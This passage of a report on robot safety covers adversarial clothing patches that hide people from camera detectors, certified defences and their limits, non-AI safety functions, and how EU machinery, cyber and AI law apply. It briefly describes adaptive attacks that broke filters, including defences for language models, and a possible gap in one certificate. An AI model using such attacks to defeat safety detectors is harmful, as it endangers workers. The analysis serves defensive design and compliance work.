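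An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when computing the directions, then check the result with the rounding in place. This is called an adaptive attack. According to *Dashed Line Defense* (2026), adaptive attacks soon defeated many defences that relied on hiding the gradient. ISO/IEC TR 5469 mentions two filters, MagNet and Defense-GAN, that failed in some scenarios. It also recommends testing input transformations with an attack that averages over many random variations of the image, much as the maker of a printed patch averages over lighting and angles.

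The pattern has continued with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes how human attackers and automated methods fully or substantially broke 12 well-known defences against harmful instructions. A manufacturer of a language-driven robot should therefore be cautious about claims that a filter blocks hostile instructions.

Zheng and colleagues found that adaptive attacks can substantially bypass existing patch defences too, although complex or randomised ones held up relatively well. The 77% for NutNet comes from patches designed to fool the detector, not the defence, so it is closer to a best case. The 60% in *PBCAT* comes from adaptive tests, so it may be stronger evidence of robustness than NutNet's 77%, although the two studies used different attacks and images.

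Keeping the defence secret offers little protection, because an attacker can buy or borrow the same machine and practise attacks on it for months.

### A guarantee worked through

A mathematical guarantee holds against every attack within its limits, including those nobody has invented yet. Randomised smoothing is a well-known way to get one. The system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to every colour value, classifies all the copies and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1.

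Let pA be the probability of the most common answer and pB that of the runner-up. In 2019 Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter showed that the answer stays the same if an attacker moves the image by a distance of less than

**R = (s/2) × (Q(pA) − Q(pB))**

The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each colour value. Q is the inverse normal distribution function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Q(0.5) is 0, Q(0.9) is about 1.28 and Q(0.1) is about −1.28.

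The formula works because moving the image by a distance r moves the cloud of noisy copies by r/s standard deviations. In the worst case, this lowers Q(pA) by r/s and raises Q(pB) by the same amount. The two values are equal when r equals R, and beyond that distance the runner-up could win.

With s = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. If the attacker moves the image by 0.3, the probability of the top answer can fall from 90% to about 75% at worst, so the answer doesn't change. At 0.64, the two answers could tie at 50%.

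An attacker who sticks a 20 by 20 pixel patch on the image can change 1,200 colour values by up to 1 each. This can move the image a distance of up to √1,200, or about 35, which is 54 times the guaranteed radius. The guarantee does not cover changes that large, or even a change in one colour of one pixel from its minimum to its maximum, which is a distance of 1.

Faint changes can also fall outside the radius. Changing every colour value in a 640 by 640 image by one brightness step moves the image by about 4.3. To cover the patch with the same probabilities, s would have to be about 27. The noise would then be 27 times as strong as the whole range from black to white, and no detector could find a person in the image.

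The guarantee also covers only whether the answer changes, not whether it is right. If the model misses a person in the original image, the certificate guarantees that it will keep missing that person. The certificate itself has a small chance of being wrong, because the system estimates pA and pB from a sample of noisy copies.

### Certificates for patches

Certificates designed for patches instead assume that the attacker can change pixels in any way inside one small area, but nowhere else. PatchCleanser, a widely used method, covers parts of the image with masks. Suppose it uses 36 masks, arranged so that at least one completely hides the patch wherever it is.

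The system classifies the image once under each of 36 masks. If all the answers agree, it returns that answer, because at least one of the masks must have hidden the patch. If they disagree, the system takes each masked copy that gave a minority answer and adds every possible second mask in turn. If the first mask already hid the patch, the answer stays the same under every second mask. If the patch is still visible, one of the second masks hides it and the answer changes to the correct one. The system returns the answer that stays the same throughout this check.

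This method is guaranteed to work on any image that the model classifies correctly under every pair of masks. A developer can check this condition beforehand by running the model on clean test images with each of the 666 mask pairs applied. The certified share is the proportion of test images that pass.

Recent scores come from *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026), *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) and *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025). PatchCURE, listed in the table, is related to PatchCleanser but more efficient.

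| Method | Test images | Patch, as share of image | Certified share |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCURE | ImageNet, 1,000 kinds of object | 0.5% | 63.5% |
| PatchCURE | ImageNet | 2% | 53.4% |
| PatchCURE | ImageNette, 10 easily distinguished kinds | 2% | 93.7% |
| PatchCleanser | Traffic signs | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| PatchCleanser, model trained on masked images | Traffic signs | 2.4% | 60.0% |
| PatchCleanser | ImageNet | 2% | 62.1% |
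| CertMask | ImageNet | 2% | 75.5% (claimed) |

The traffic-sign results depend heavily on training. A model that has never seen masked images often misclassifies them, so the certificate almost never applies. The improved version lowered accuracy on ordinary signs by only 2.4 percentage points, but the researchers trained each model once and tested only patches inserted into image files.

The CertMask figure needs an independent check. The method makes masked copies of the input, using one round of masks that hides every possible patch position exactly k times (k = 6 in the main tests). If the answers disagree and one appears exactly k times, the method returns that one. Otherwise, it returns the majority answer. This rule, as Lyu and colleagues describe it, seems to leave a gap, because an attacker could try to design a patch that lets the model answer correctly on one extra copy. The correct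 answer would then appear seven times, and the method would return the attacker's answer, which is in the majority.

Even a sound certificate of this type covers less than a machine needs. If a camera's view is twice as wide as the distance to the person, a patch 24 centimetres wide, like those Yan and colleagues printed, exceeds 2% of a square image once the wearer is closer than about 85 centimetres. The guarantee therefore ends just as the person comes within reach of the arm. At 1.5 metres, a patterned jacket front of 50 by 70 centimetres covers about 4%. Zhou and colleagues report that PatchCURE could not certify any image against two patches of 48 by 48 pixels, each covering about 4.6% of the image.

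They also identify a problem that matters when the machine is running. The usual masking certificate can never apply to an image whose patch has already fooled the model, because the mask that hides the patch produces a different answer. The system may still return the correct answer, but it can't prove that the answer is correct. Their own method, which uses up to four masks at once, could certify its answer for 35.1% of such images with a 0.5% patch and 24.8% with a 2% patch.

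A machine may not need the correct answer. It can stop whenever the model gives different answers for masked copies of the same image, an approach called certified detection. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report from the same research group, extends the guarantee to some images that earlier methods could not certify, either because the model misclassified them or because it gave different answers for their masked copies.

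All these scores are for classifiers, which give one answer for a whole image, whereas a person detector has to find each person separately. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* describes ObjectSeeker, which certifies detectors against patches that hide objects. It does not need to know a patch's shape, size or position, and its certified share was 10 to 40 percentage points above earlier methods. Because ObjectSeeker masks parts of the image, it still has to recognise a person from what remains visible. The head and legs remain when the mask covers a patch on the chest, but a mask that covers a patterned overall also hides the person.

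### Safety functions that do not need the learned component

A conventional safety function protects people even if the model's resistance to adversarial input can't be guaranteed. ISO/IEC TR 5469 describes a robust architecture as preferable to improving the AI component alone, and gives two arrangements that suit machines well. One is a back-up function built without AI, which can be as simple as cutting the power. The other is a supervisor that keeps the machine within a safe range of movement, whatever the learned component outputs.

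Suppose the palletising robot has a camera that slows the arm when somebody approaches, and a safety laser scanner that stops it when anything crosses a line on the floor. A patterned jacket might fool the camera but not the scanner, so the designer has to place the line as if the camera always failed. The arm takes half a second to stop from full speed, which puts the line 80 centimetres outside the robot's reach. If the designer instead assumes that the camera has already slowed the arm enough to stop in 0.2 seconds, the line moves in to 32 centimetres. Someone the camera has missed could then be 48 centimetres inside the arm's reach before it stops.

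The scanner also has to operate independently of the camera model. Some scanners can switch between a large and a small protective zone. If the model is allowed to select the small zone when it detects nobody, an input that fools it also reduces the scanner's protection. The model, like the ordinary program, should only be able to make a safety function stricter.

A limit on where a machine can go has to account for braking distance. An automated truck that brakes at 2 m/s² would overshoot the edge of its permitted area if the supervisor cut its motor only when it got there. The supervisor can instead cap the truck's speed at √(2 × braking rate × distance to the edge), which gives 2 m/s at 1 metre from the edge and 1 m/s at 25 centimetres. A real system would leave extra room for reaction time.

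Under section 1.2.1 of the Machinery Regulation, machines with self-evolving behaviour or logic (broadly, behaviour that develops through learning) must not perform actions beyond their defined task and movement space. The rule suits this design because a supervisor can enforce the movement space without determining why the model commanded a move outside it. Enforcing the task is much harder. A robot can drop a sack beside the pallet without leaving its movement space or breaking a speed limit. The rule also doesn't protect people inside the movement space, so limits on speed and force still matter there.

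ISO/IEC TR 5469 grades uses of AI by their influence on safety. Applied to the palletising robot, its usage levels might look like this:

| What the learned component does | Usage level |
|---|---|
| Decides when to stop the arm for a person | A1 |
| Checks whether the scanner's window is dirty and reports it | A2 |
| Helps engineers develop the safety program, and has no role afterwards | B1 or B2 |
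| Slows the arm early, so the scanner has to stop it less often | C |
| Chooses where the next sack goes, with no influence on the safety functions | D |

At level D, designers can follow the existing functional safety standards. At the other levels, the approach depends on the technology. Deep learning models usually fall into Class II or Class III. For Class II, designers can supplement the existing standards with extra requirements and tests. For Class III, according to the report, no suitable methods were known when it was published. A designer who moves the camera from A1 to D therefore no longer has to show that the model is safe enough for that role, but needs a scanner and some floor space.

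ISO/IEC TR 5469 accepts that protection against adversarial input can sometimes be left out if the only possible victims are also the possible attackers. Manufacturers should treat this advice carefully. A worker who wears a pattern to keep the robot moving seems to fit that description, but wearing one is foreseeable misuse, and a borrowed jacket can endanger somebody who doesn't know what its pattern does.

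The report is guidance and sets no binding requirements. ISO and IEC are developing a series with the same title, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which is meant to set them. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* lists Part 1, on requirements, as a project begun in February 2025, and BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes Part 2 as guidance. ISO/IEC registered Part 3, on examples of application, in May 2024. According to BSI, the series includes general considerations of how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system. These sources describe projects, so a manufacturer should check whether a part has been published before citing it in a technical file. Even a published technical specification would not be a harmonised standard under the Regulation.

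### When only a camera can see the person

A harvesting robot in tall maize always has stalks in front of it, so it could not move if a laser scanner stopped it for every object. A camera may be the only sensor that can detect a person kneeling between the rows. The same problem arises in a warehouse where people share aisles with goods of many shapes.

A pressure-sensitive bumper is one alternative, if the force of contact is enough to distinguish a person from a stalk. But the robot has to stop before it fully compresses the bumper. With 20 centimetres of travel and braking at 2 m/s², the highest safe speed is about 0.9 m/s, even if the robot reacts instantly. A robot designed to drive at 2 m/s would lose more than half its speed. A bumper also does little to protect someone lying under the wheels of a heavy machine. The owner could instead keep people out of the field while the robot works,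 which is easy on a fenced farm but impractical on a public footpath.

Adding a thermal camera helps if either camera alone can stop the robot. Suppose the ordinary camera misses one person in 100 and the thermal camera one in 50. If the misses are independent, both cameras miss the same person once in 5,000 cases. But on a day when the ground is as warm as skin, the thermal camera may miss nearly everyone, so an attacker only has to fool the ordinary one. ISO/IEC TR 5469 recommends diverse sensors but also notes that using several different models does not always protect a system against adversarial attack. Feeding both images into one learned model is riskier than letting each camera trigger a stop independently, because a pattern that misleads the shared model could defeat both cameras.

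If the camera still has to be the safety function, the manufacturer can combine adversarial training, an alarm that slows the robot when images look unusual, and tests by attackers who know the whole design. Each makes an attack harder, but together they don't provide a known failure rate, as an interlock does. The manufacturer could argue that Annex III takes the limits of the state of the art into account, but that argument would be hard to make for a fast robot if a slower one, or one with a driver, could do the same job safely.

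## How do the Machinery Regulation, the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act fit together?

The Machinery Regulation protects people from being injured by machines, while the Cyber Resilience Act protects digital products and their users from intruders. The AI Act now hardly applies to machines directly. Instead, the European Commission must add the Act's requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation so that they apply to machinery by 2 August 2028.

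Suppose a manufacturer sells the palletising robot with a camera instead of a fence. A trained model stops the arm when it detects somebody nearby, and engineers can connect to the controller through a router.

| Law | What it protects | Whom it binds | What it means for the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | People's health and safety and, where appropriate, property | Manufacturers, importers, distributors, and anyone who substantially modifies a machine | No foreseeable attack may make the arm hit someone |
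| Cyber Resilience Act | The security of connected products, including their data and availability | Manufacturers, importers and distributors | The manufacturer must also deal with a flaw that could only stop production |
| AI Act | Health, safety and fundamental rights | Providers and users of AI systems, but with few direct duties for machinery | It determines whether the detector counts as high-risk |

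The date of sale determines which rules the robot has to meet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act, applies in full from 11 December 2027, 325 days after the Machinery Regulation does. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, according to HoldTechFiles' *Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), Regulation (EU) 2024/2847*.

| Robot sold in | Safety law | Cyber Resilience Act | Requirements written for AI |
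|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | Machinery Directive | Reporting only | None |
| March 2027 | Machinery Regulation | Reporting only | Rules on "self-evolving" behaviour, if the detector has it |
| January 2028 | Machinery Regulation | All duties | As in March 2027 |
| September 2028 | Machinery Regulation | All duties | Also the Commission's additions to Annex III, if the detector is high-risk |

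### What the Cyber Resilience Act adds

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software that connect to a device or network. It also covers remote services that the manufacturer provides and the product needs for one of its functions. It can therefore cover the server at the far end of a maintenance connection, which the draft standard EN 50742 leaves out.

Products must be free of known exploitable vulnerabilities when they go on sale and must have a secure default configuration, according to Danish Standards' *Essential cybersecurity requirements and definitions* (2025). A secure default configuration should rule out factory passwords, which helped the intruders at the Polish energy sites. But a manufacturer and a business customer can agree on a different configuration for a tailor-made product, as many production machines are.

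The Machinery Regulation's requirements apply mainly to a machine's condition on the day of sale. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the manufacturer must also handle vulnerabilities for a support period of at least five years, unless customers are likely to use the product for less time. The support period should reflect how long customers will use the product, so five years would be hard to defend for a robot built to last twenty. But the Act also lets manufacturers take into account how long their suppliers support core components. A manufacturer could therefore justify a shorter period by citing a controller that its supplier will patch for only ten years.

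Manufacturers must keep a software bill of materials, a list of the software in a product, so that they can find out which products contain a flawed component. According to KANBrief, a program can compare these lists with newly reported flaws to identify the affected products.

#### Reporting an attack

A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its robot must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. For a severe security incident, the first two deadlines are the same, but the final report is due a month after the fuller notification. The manufacturer must send these reports to a national incident response team and to ENISA, and must also inform affected users.

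Under Article 69, these reporting duties also apply to products sold before December 2027. The maker of a connected robot sold in 2020 must therefore report attacks on it, but does not have to make it meet the Act's other requirements unless someone substantially modifies it.

The reporting period starts only when the manufacturer becomes aware of the problem. The Polish heating plant first blamed a contractor for its stoppage, and a factory that makes the same mistake will not tell the robot's manufacturer about an attack.

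#### Machines that fall under both laws

Machinery that falls under both the Cyber Resilience Act and the Machinery Regulation has to comply with both. According to Recital 53 of the Act, meeting its requirements "could facilitate" compliance with sections 1.1.9 and 1.2.1 of Annex III to the Machinery Regulation. The manufacturer has to demonstrate the overlap, for example by applying a harmonised standard after a risk assessment that covers the shared risks. Signed updates might help meet the requirements of both laws, but a reset button positioned with a clear view of the robot cell helps only with the Machinery Regulation.

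The Cyber Resilience Act and the Machinery Regulation can also treat the same update differently. Suppose a manufacturer retrains a machine's person detector to resist printed patterns, and the new version misses slightly more people in ordinary clothes. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, an update meant to reduce cybersecurity risk is not a substantial modification if its intended purpose stays the same. Under the Machinery Regulation, it could be one if the manufacturer had not planned it and the extra misses call for significant new protective measures. A manufacturer should therefore include retraining in the original risk assessment, and test each new version on ordinary images as well as on attacks.

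#### What a cybersecurity certificate proves

Under Article 20(9) of the Machinery Regulation (consolidated text on EUR-Lex), a machine or related product is presumed to meet sections 1.1.9 and 1.2.1 if it has a certificate or statement of conformity from a certification scheme under the EU's Cybersecurity Act, Regulation (EU) 2019/881. The presumption applies only as far as the certificate or statement covers those sections. The EU's scheme based on Common Criteria is an example.

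A private IEC 62443 certificate does not create this presumption of conformity, although it can still be useful evidence. A certificate for one component does not cover the whole robot. If the safety controller has an EU certificate, the manufacturer still has to show that nobody can bypass the controller through the operator panel or the gate's reset circuit. A certificate that covers only the controller's resistance to tampering is also not evidence that the camera can detect a person in a patterned jacket.

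### What happened to the AI Act

Annex I of the AI Act lists the EU product laws it interacts with. The Act's requirements for high-risk AI apply directly to products under the laws in Section A, but mostly not to products under those in Section B. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery from Section A to Section B, with the stated aims of simplifying the rules and avoiding overlaps.

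Only a few parts of the AI Act still apply directly to AI in machinery, including Article 6(1), which determines whether a system is high-risk, and a rule on testing in real-world conditions.

To replace the rest, the Commission must amend Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are rules that Parliament and the Council have authorised it to make. The additions must reflect the AI Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity, as well as its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and serious incidents.

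The AI Act also requires organisations that use high-risk AI to take steps such as assigning trained people to oversee it. The Commission does not have to carry these duties over, so a factory that uses the palletising robot may have no equivalent duty under EU AI law. The factory would still have to protect its workers under workplace safety law.

If the Commission is late with the delegated acts, no requirements equivalent to the AI Act's will apply to machinery on 2 August 2028. Under the old arrangement, the AI Act's requirements would have applied from that date without further action by the Commission. Parliament and the Council have two months to object to a delegated act and can extend this by two more, so the Commission should notify them by about the beginning of April 2028. Manufacturers will need the text much earlier, because a detector's training data is hard to replace just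 before sale.

#### When a learned component counts as high-risk

The July Regulation also narrowed the meaning of "safety component" in the AI Act. A component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or similar purposes is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

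For the palletising robot, the detector that stops the arm is clearly a safety component. A model that chooses where the next sack goes is probably not one if separate limits keep people safe when it chooses badly, but it may count as one if a misplaced sack could fall on someone. Moving a learned component out of the safety function can therefore also spare the manufacturer the extra requirements.

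### What Article 15 asks for

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Robustness means coping with errors and unexpected situations, and measures such as backups and fail-safe plans may help achieve it. Cybersecurity means resisting unauthorised third parties who try to exploit a system's vulnerabilities to change its use, output or performance.

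The cybersecurity paragraph names the attacks that the Machinery Regulation leaves to interpretation. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for:

- data poisoning, which manipulates the training data
- model poisoning, which manipulates ready-made components used in training
- adversarial examples, the Act's term for adversarial inputs
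- attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model

For the palletising robot, this would remove the doubt about training data that an attacker corrupted before the machine existed. A requirement in Annex III that reflects Article 15 should cover that case expressly. It would still be impossible to guarantee that no pattern can fool the detector, and the words "where appropriate" do not require such proof.

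Accidental and deliberate patterns would fall under different parts of Article 15 of the AI Act. A shirt that happens to confuse the robot's camera is a robustness problem, while one designed to confuse it is a cybersecurity problem. The distinction matters because Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act provides a shortcut for cybersecurity but not for accuracy or robustness. A high-risk AI product that meets that Act's requirements also satisfies the cybersecurity part of Article 15, provided the declaration of conformity demonstrates the required level of protection. Article 15 no longer applies directly to machinery, so the robot's manufacturer would benefit only if the Commission also provided a similar shortcut in the Machinery Regulation.

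#### What applies before August 2028

Until then, a learned detector must still meet the existing essential requirements. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, stresses that these still apply in full. From January 2027 they include point (a) of section 1.2.1, which covers attempts to deceive the camera.

From December 2027, the manufacturer must also consider the Cyber Resilience Act's ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities. The Act counts a vulnerability as exploitable if an adversary could use it effectively under practical operating conditions. A manufacturer who knows that a printed patch hides people from its robot's camera would have difficulty arguing that the weakness is not exploitable.

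Recital 51 of the Cyber Resilience Act weakens the argument that misreading a scene is a safety problem and not a cybersecurity one, because it includes adversarial attacks and data poisoning in the cybersecurity risk assessment for high-risk AI. But the AI Act's rule for classifying AI in products as high-risk does not apply until August 2028. For the first eight months that the Cyber Resilience Act fully applies, the recital therefore indicates that Act's approach but does not directly settle the question.

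#### Standards on AI cybersecurity

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting a standard on the cybersecurity of AI systems, prEN 18282. When the European Union postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules in July 2026, it cited late standards as one reason. In August, EUROGIP reported that no harmonised standards on AI were available under the Machinery Regulation either.

Until the EU cites standards on high-risk AI under the Machinery Regulation, the Regulation's new Article 20(10) lets a manufacturer use harmonised standards cited under the AI Act and benefit from the same presumption of conformity. This only helps once such standards exist. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that a separate request for standards on AI-enabled machinery is planned.

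The Commission wants to carry most older machinery standards over from the Directive, according to CECE's *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)*, a report on the group's April 2026 meeting. Where a standard does not cover new requirements, such as those on cybersecurity or AI-based safety functions, the EU will cite it with restrictions. Such a standard could still support the robot's mechanical design but would give no presumption of conformity for its detector.

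### What "self-evolving" means

Products listed in Part A of the Machinery Regulation's Annex I always need a notified body. The list includes safety components that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and ensure safety functions. It also includes machines with such systems built in, but only in respect of those systems. The Regulation does not define "self-evolving", and IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* reports that industry representatives considered its meaning unsettled.

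The dispute is about whether models that stop learning before the sale count as self-evolving. Engineers normally train a person detector, test it and then freeze it, so its weights stay the same on every robot. On a narrow reading, such a model is not self-evolving, because its behaviour changes only if somebody installs a new version. Two recitals of the European Union's Machinery Regulation support this reading. Recital 12 describes machines that "can learn to perform new actions", and recital 32 requires manufacturers to assess risks from an intended evolution of behaviour during a machine's life.

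On a wide reading, the phrase covers any safety function whose behaviour developed through training. Supporters can argue that the narrow reading leaves Part A almost empty, since few manufacturers would sell a safety function that keeps changing itself at the customer's factory. A frozen detector is also as hard to inspect as one that keeps learning, and a printed pattern can fool either. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), as summarised by IBF Solutions, considers assessment by a notified body crucial for machines with AI safety functions and does not limit this to machines that keep learning.

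Some systems fall between these cases. A robot might send images to its manufacturer, which retrains the detector on a server and installs a new version every month. The detector's behaviour evolves with use, but people decide when to change it. The word "partially" makes this system harder to exclude than one that never changes.

The narrow reading fits the wording better, because "self" has little meaning if engineers make every change, but the wide reading better serves the purpose of independent assessment. Until the official guide or a court settles the question, using a notified body is the safer choice for a detector that is people's only protection from the arm.

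The answer also affects whether the AI requirements due in 2028 apply. Under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, a safety component is high-risk only if the product law requires a third-party assessment. Industrial robots themselves are not listed in Annex I of the Machinery Regulation. If the detector is built into the robot and frozen, the narrow reading could therefore exempt it from both notified-body assessment and the AI requirements.

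The result may differ if the manufacturer buys the same detector as a separate safety component, because Part B includes protective devices that detect people. For Part B products, following harmonised standards can replace the notified body. The amended AI Act assumes, for Section A products, that a product with this option can still be high-risk. It would be odd if the same frozen model were high-risk in a separate housing but not inside the robot.

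### The request for a delay

Industry associations tried to postpone some of these rules. An earlier position paper asked for the cybersecurity requirements to apply only from 11 December 2027, and for the rules on self-evolving systems to be delayed by at least 24 months, counted from completion of the official guide's interpretation. CEMA's *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026), dated 19 January and signed by five European associations, dropped the request on AI without giving a reason. IBF Solutions suggests the associations may have thought a narrower request was more likely to succeed.

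They mainly argued that manufacturers would have to do two rounds of compliance work within a year. They also pointed out that standards would arrive late, that cybersecurity specialists were scarce, and that nobody had explained what authorities expect from the logs required by section 1.2.1(f). They estimated the cost at more than €1 million for each platform architecture, the common technical basis of a range of machines. About €1.2 million of the itemised €1.33 million pays for six full-time staff over two years.

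These figures do not show how much a delay would save, because manufacturers would need many of the same staff for the Cyber Resilience Act anyway. The associations put the cost of duplication at €5 million for some manufacturers, but called 70% of it "generic and unavoidable". If manufacturers would incur that 70% regardless of the date, a delay could save them at most €1.5 million.

The request was also narrower than its title suggests. It listed section 1.1.9 and point (f) of section 1.2.1 for postponement, although one passage refers to all of section 1.2.1. On a strict reading, point (a) of that section, which includes the duty to withstand malicious attempts, would still have applied from January 2027. Manufacturers would then have had to protect control systems against attackers before the detailed rules on corruption applied.

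In reply to the earlier paper, ETUC argued that companies that had not acted since the new requirements were announced would not act if given more time. A few member states and a consumer association also opposed a delay at the expert group's November 2025 meeting, according to CECE, one of the associations behind the request. Another objection is that a robot sold without protection in the 325 days between the two dates could remain in use for twenty years.

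The Commission did not commit to a delay at that meeting. The EU amended the Machinery Regulation in July 2026 without postponing its cybersecurity requirements, and IBF Solutions' list of amendments up to 27 July includes no postponement. Manufacturers should therefore plan to meet the requirements by 20 January 2027.

### How the United States differs

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, added cybersecurity requirements, but only for matters that affect robot safety. Part 1 is for robot manufacturers, and Part 2 is for companies that build robots into complete cells. The US version, ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, is voluntary unless a contract or a local rule requires it.

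US federal workplace law puts the main duty on the employer. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has no standard for robots, so it relies on general rules, such as those on machine guarding, and on employers' duty to keep workplaces free from "recognized hazards" likely to cause death or serious harm. An industry standard can help OSHA show that a hazard is recognised. In the palletising example, OSHA could act against the factory that left the router open, and an injured worker might sue the robot's manufacturer under state product liability law.

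Before selling the robot in the EU, the manufacturer has to show that the robot can withstand foreseeable attacks. An American manufacturer may do the same work to satisfy customers or reduce the risk of a lawsuit, but no general federal law requires this proof before sale. If it exports the robot to the EU, it will need that evidence.

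## What evidence can an assessor ask for?

An assessor can ask for the technical file, which must explain how the machine meets the essential requirements, and for the drawings, test results and software records that support that explanation. The manufacturer is the only assessor of most machines before they are sold. A notified body examines some of the riskier categories, and national market surveillance authorities can check any machine. None of this evidence proves that an attack will fail, so an assessor also needs to know what each document does not show.

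### Who assesses a machine

Under Article 25 of the European Union's Machinery Regulation, a manufacturer whose product does not appear in Annex I carries out the assessment alone. It compiles the technical file, ensures that each machine matches it, signs the EU declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking. This procedure applies to the fenced palletising robot even if anyone on the internet can reach its router, because Annex I does not list industrial robots.

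Attacks are unlikely to change that list soon. When the Commission considers a new category, Article 6 directs it to evidence such as accident data, defects that authorities have found and reports of near misses. If a factory records an attack as a fault, it will not appear as an attack in these data. The minutes of the Commission's expert group meeting in April 2026 mention inconsistent national data even for ordinary accidents.

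Where the law requires a notified body, the manufacturer can choose among three procedures.

| Procedure | What the notified body examines | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Type-examination | The technical file and a specimen machine, after which the manufacturer checks its own production | Models built in series |
| Full quality assurance | The manufacturer's system for designing, building and testing, through audits and unexpected visits | Companies with many models |
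| Unit verification | The individual machine | One-off machines |

The notified body must be independent, and Article 30 bars it from consultancy work that could compromise its judgement. A manufacturer that hires a test laboratory to redesign its remote access should therefore have a different organisation certify the result.

#### When connected machines in Part B need a notified body

According to the European Commission's minutes, the new cybersecurity requirements may make a notified body necessary for Part B products, such as manually loaded metal presses, if they have digital elements that no suitable standard covers. A manufacturer that has assessed its own presses for years could need outside approval in 2027 because they now have a network connection.

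EN 50742 should close this gap once the EU cites it. However, Article 25 refers to standards "specific to that category" of machinery, and EN 50742 covers machinery in general. The minutes refer to "supplementary harmonised standards", so the Commission apparently accepts a press standard combined with a general one.

A manufacturer that holds a type-examination certificate under the old Directive can keep it until it expires, but the machine still has to meet the new requirements. The notified body can issue a supplementary certificate limited to cybersecurity, AI safety, or both.

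#### Learned safety components

A notified body must always assess safety functions with "self-evolving" behaviour, though the meaning of that term is disputed. The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026) contains the notified bodies' agreed answers to some practical questions, which they apply as general guidance.

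Under sheet 00.513, a notified body assesses only the machine's embedded learned system. If the palletising robot uses a self-evolving detector, the body examines the detector but not the router or the gate's reset circuit. An intruder who cannot fool the detector may attack one of those instead, and only the manufacturer assesses them.

Under Sheet 00.514, machinery notified bodies may check high-risk AI against the AI Act without becoming full notified bodies under that Act, provided they meet some of its conditions for notified bodies. However, the sheet predates the July 2026 amendment, so until the Commission adds AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, a notified body will mainly check a detector against the existing Annex III.

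#### How long a certificate lasts

The rules on notified bodies already apply (Baker McKenzie, 2025), so a manufacturer can apply for a certificate before January 2027. A type-examination certificate lasts at most five years. Under sheet 00.518 of the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery, the five years run from the date of issue, but the manufacturer can use the certificate only from 20 January 2027. A certificate issued on 20 July 2026 is therefore usable for at most four and a half years.

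The manufacturer must tell the notified body about any modification that may affect conformity, and the body must approve it. A manufacturer that retrains its detector every month could need twelve approvals a year. Waiting for approval can delay a security fix, so the manufacturer and the notified body should agree in advance which tests each new version has to pass.

The notified body must also keep up with the state of the art. If researchers publish a clothing pattern that fools a certified detector, the body has to decide whether to investigate. If it withdraws the certificate, the manufacturer must stop placing that model on the market.

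#### Market surveillance authorities

Market surveillance authorities can check any machine after it goes on sale. If they have sufficient reason to believe that it presents a risk, they evaluate it against all the relevant requirements. If it fails, they order the manufacturer to correct it, and can restrict its sale or have it recalled if the manufacturer does not. Member states set the penalties, which may include criminal penalties for serious infringements.

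An authority can also act when the technical file is missing or incomplete, without showing that the machine is dangerous. If the manufacturer does not complete the file, the authority must restrict sales or make sure the machine leaves the market. A manufacturer that never assessed the threats to a connected machine could face these measures even if nobody has ever hacked the machine.

Point (a) of section 1.2.1 expressly refers to malicious attempts, and a recital cannot override it. A manufacturer therefore has a weak defence if it argues that attacks are unlawful and that recital 69 limits non-compliance to conditions of use that result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour".

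Few inspectors will read these files. The European Commission described market surveillance authorities as under-resourced when it presented its plans to revise the general rules on market surveillance. Many manufacturers can expect questions only after an accident. By then the robot may have run for years and several technicians may have changed its settings, so the records inside the machine matter as much as the file.

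### What the technical file must hold

The manufacturer must draw up the file before placing the machine on the market. Annex IV lists its contents in fifteen points. The right-hand column gives examples of what an assessor interested in attacks could look for.

| Point in Annex IV, Part A | What the file must hold | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Description of the machine and its intended use | Every connection, and the network the manufacturer expects |
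| (b) | Risk assessment, with the applicable requirements, the protective measures and any remaining risks | Reasons for each judgement about what attackers can do |
| (c), (d) | Drawings and circuit diagrams, with explanations | A wire or data link between the ordinary program and the safety functions |
| (e), (f) | Harmonised standards applied, and other specifications where the manufacturer did not apply them fully | Which parts of EN 50742 or IEC 62443 the manufacturer used |
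| (g) | Results of calculations, tests and inspections | Penetration tests and measured stopping times |
| (h), (l) | Measures that keep production in line with the design | How each machine gets the right software and its own passwords |
| (i) | Instructions for use | Security tasks left to the buyer |
| (j), (k) | Declarations for products built into the machine | Conditions attached to bought components |
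| (m) | Source code or programming logic of safety-related software, on request | The logic behind a safety function |
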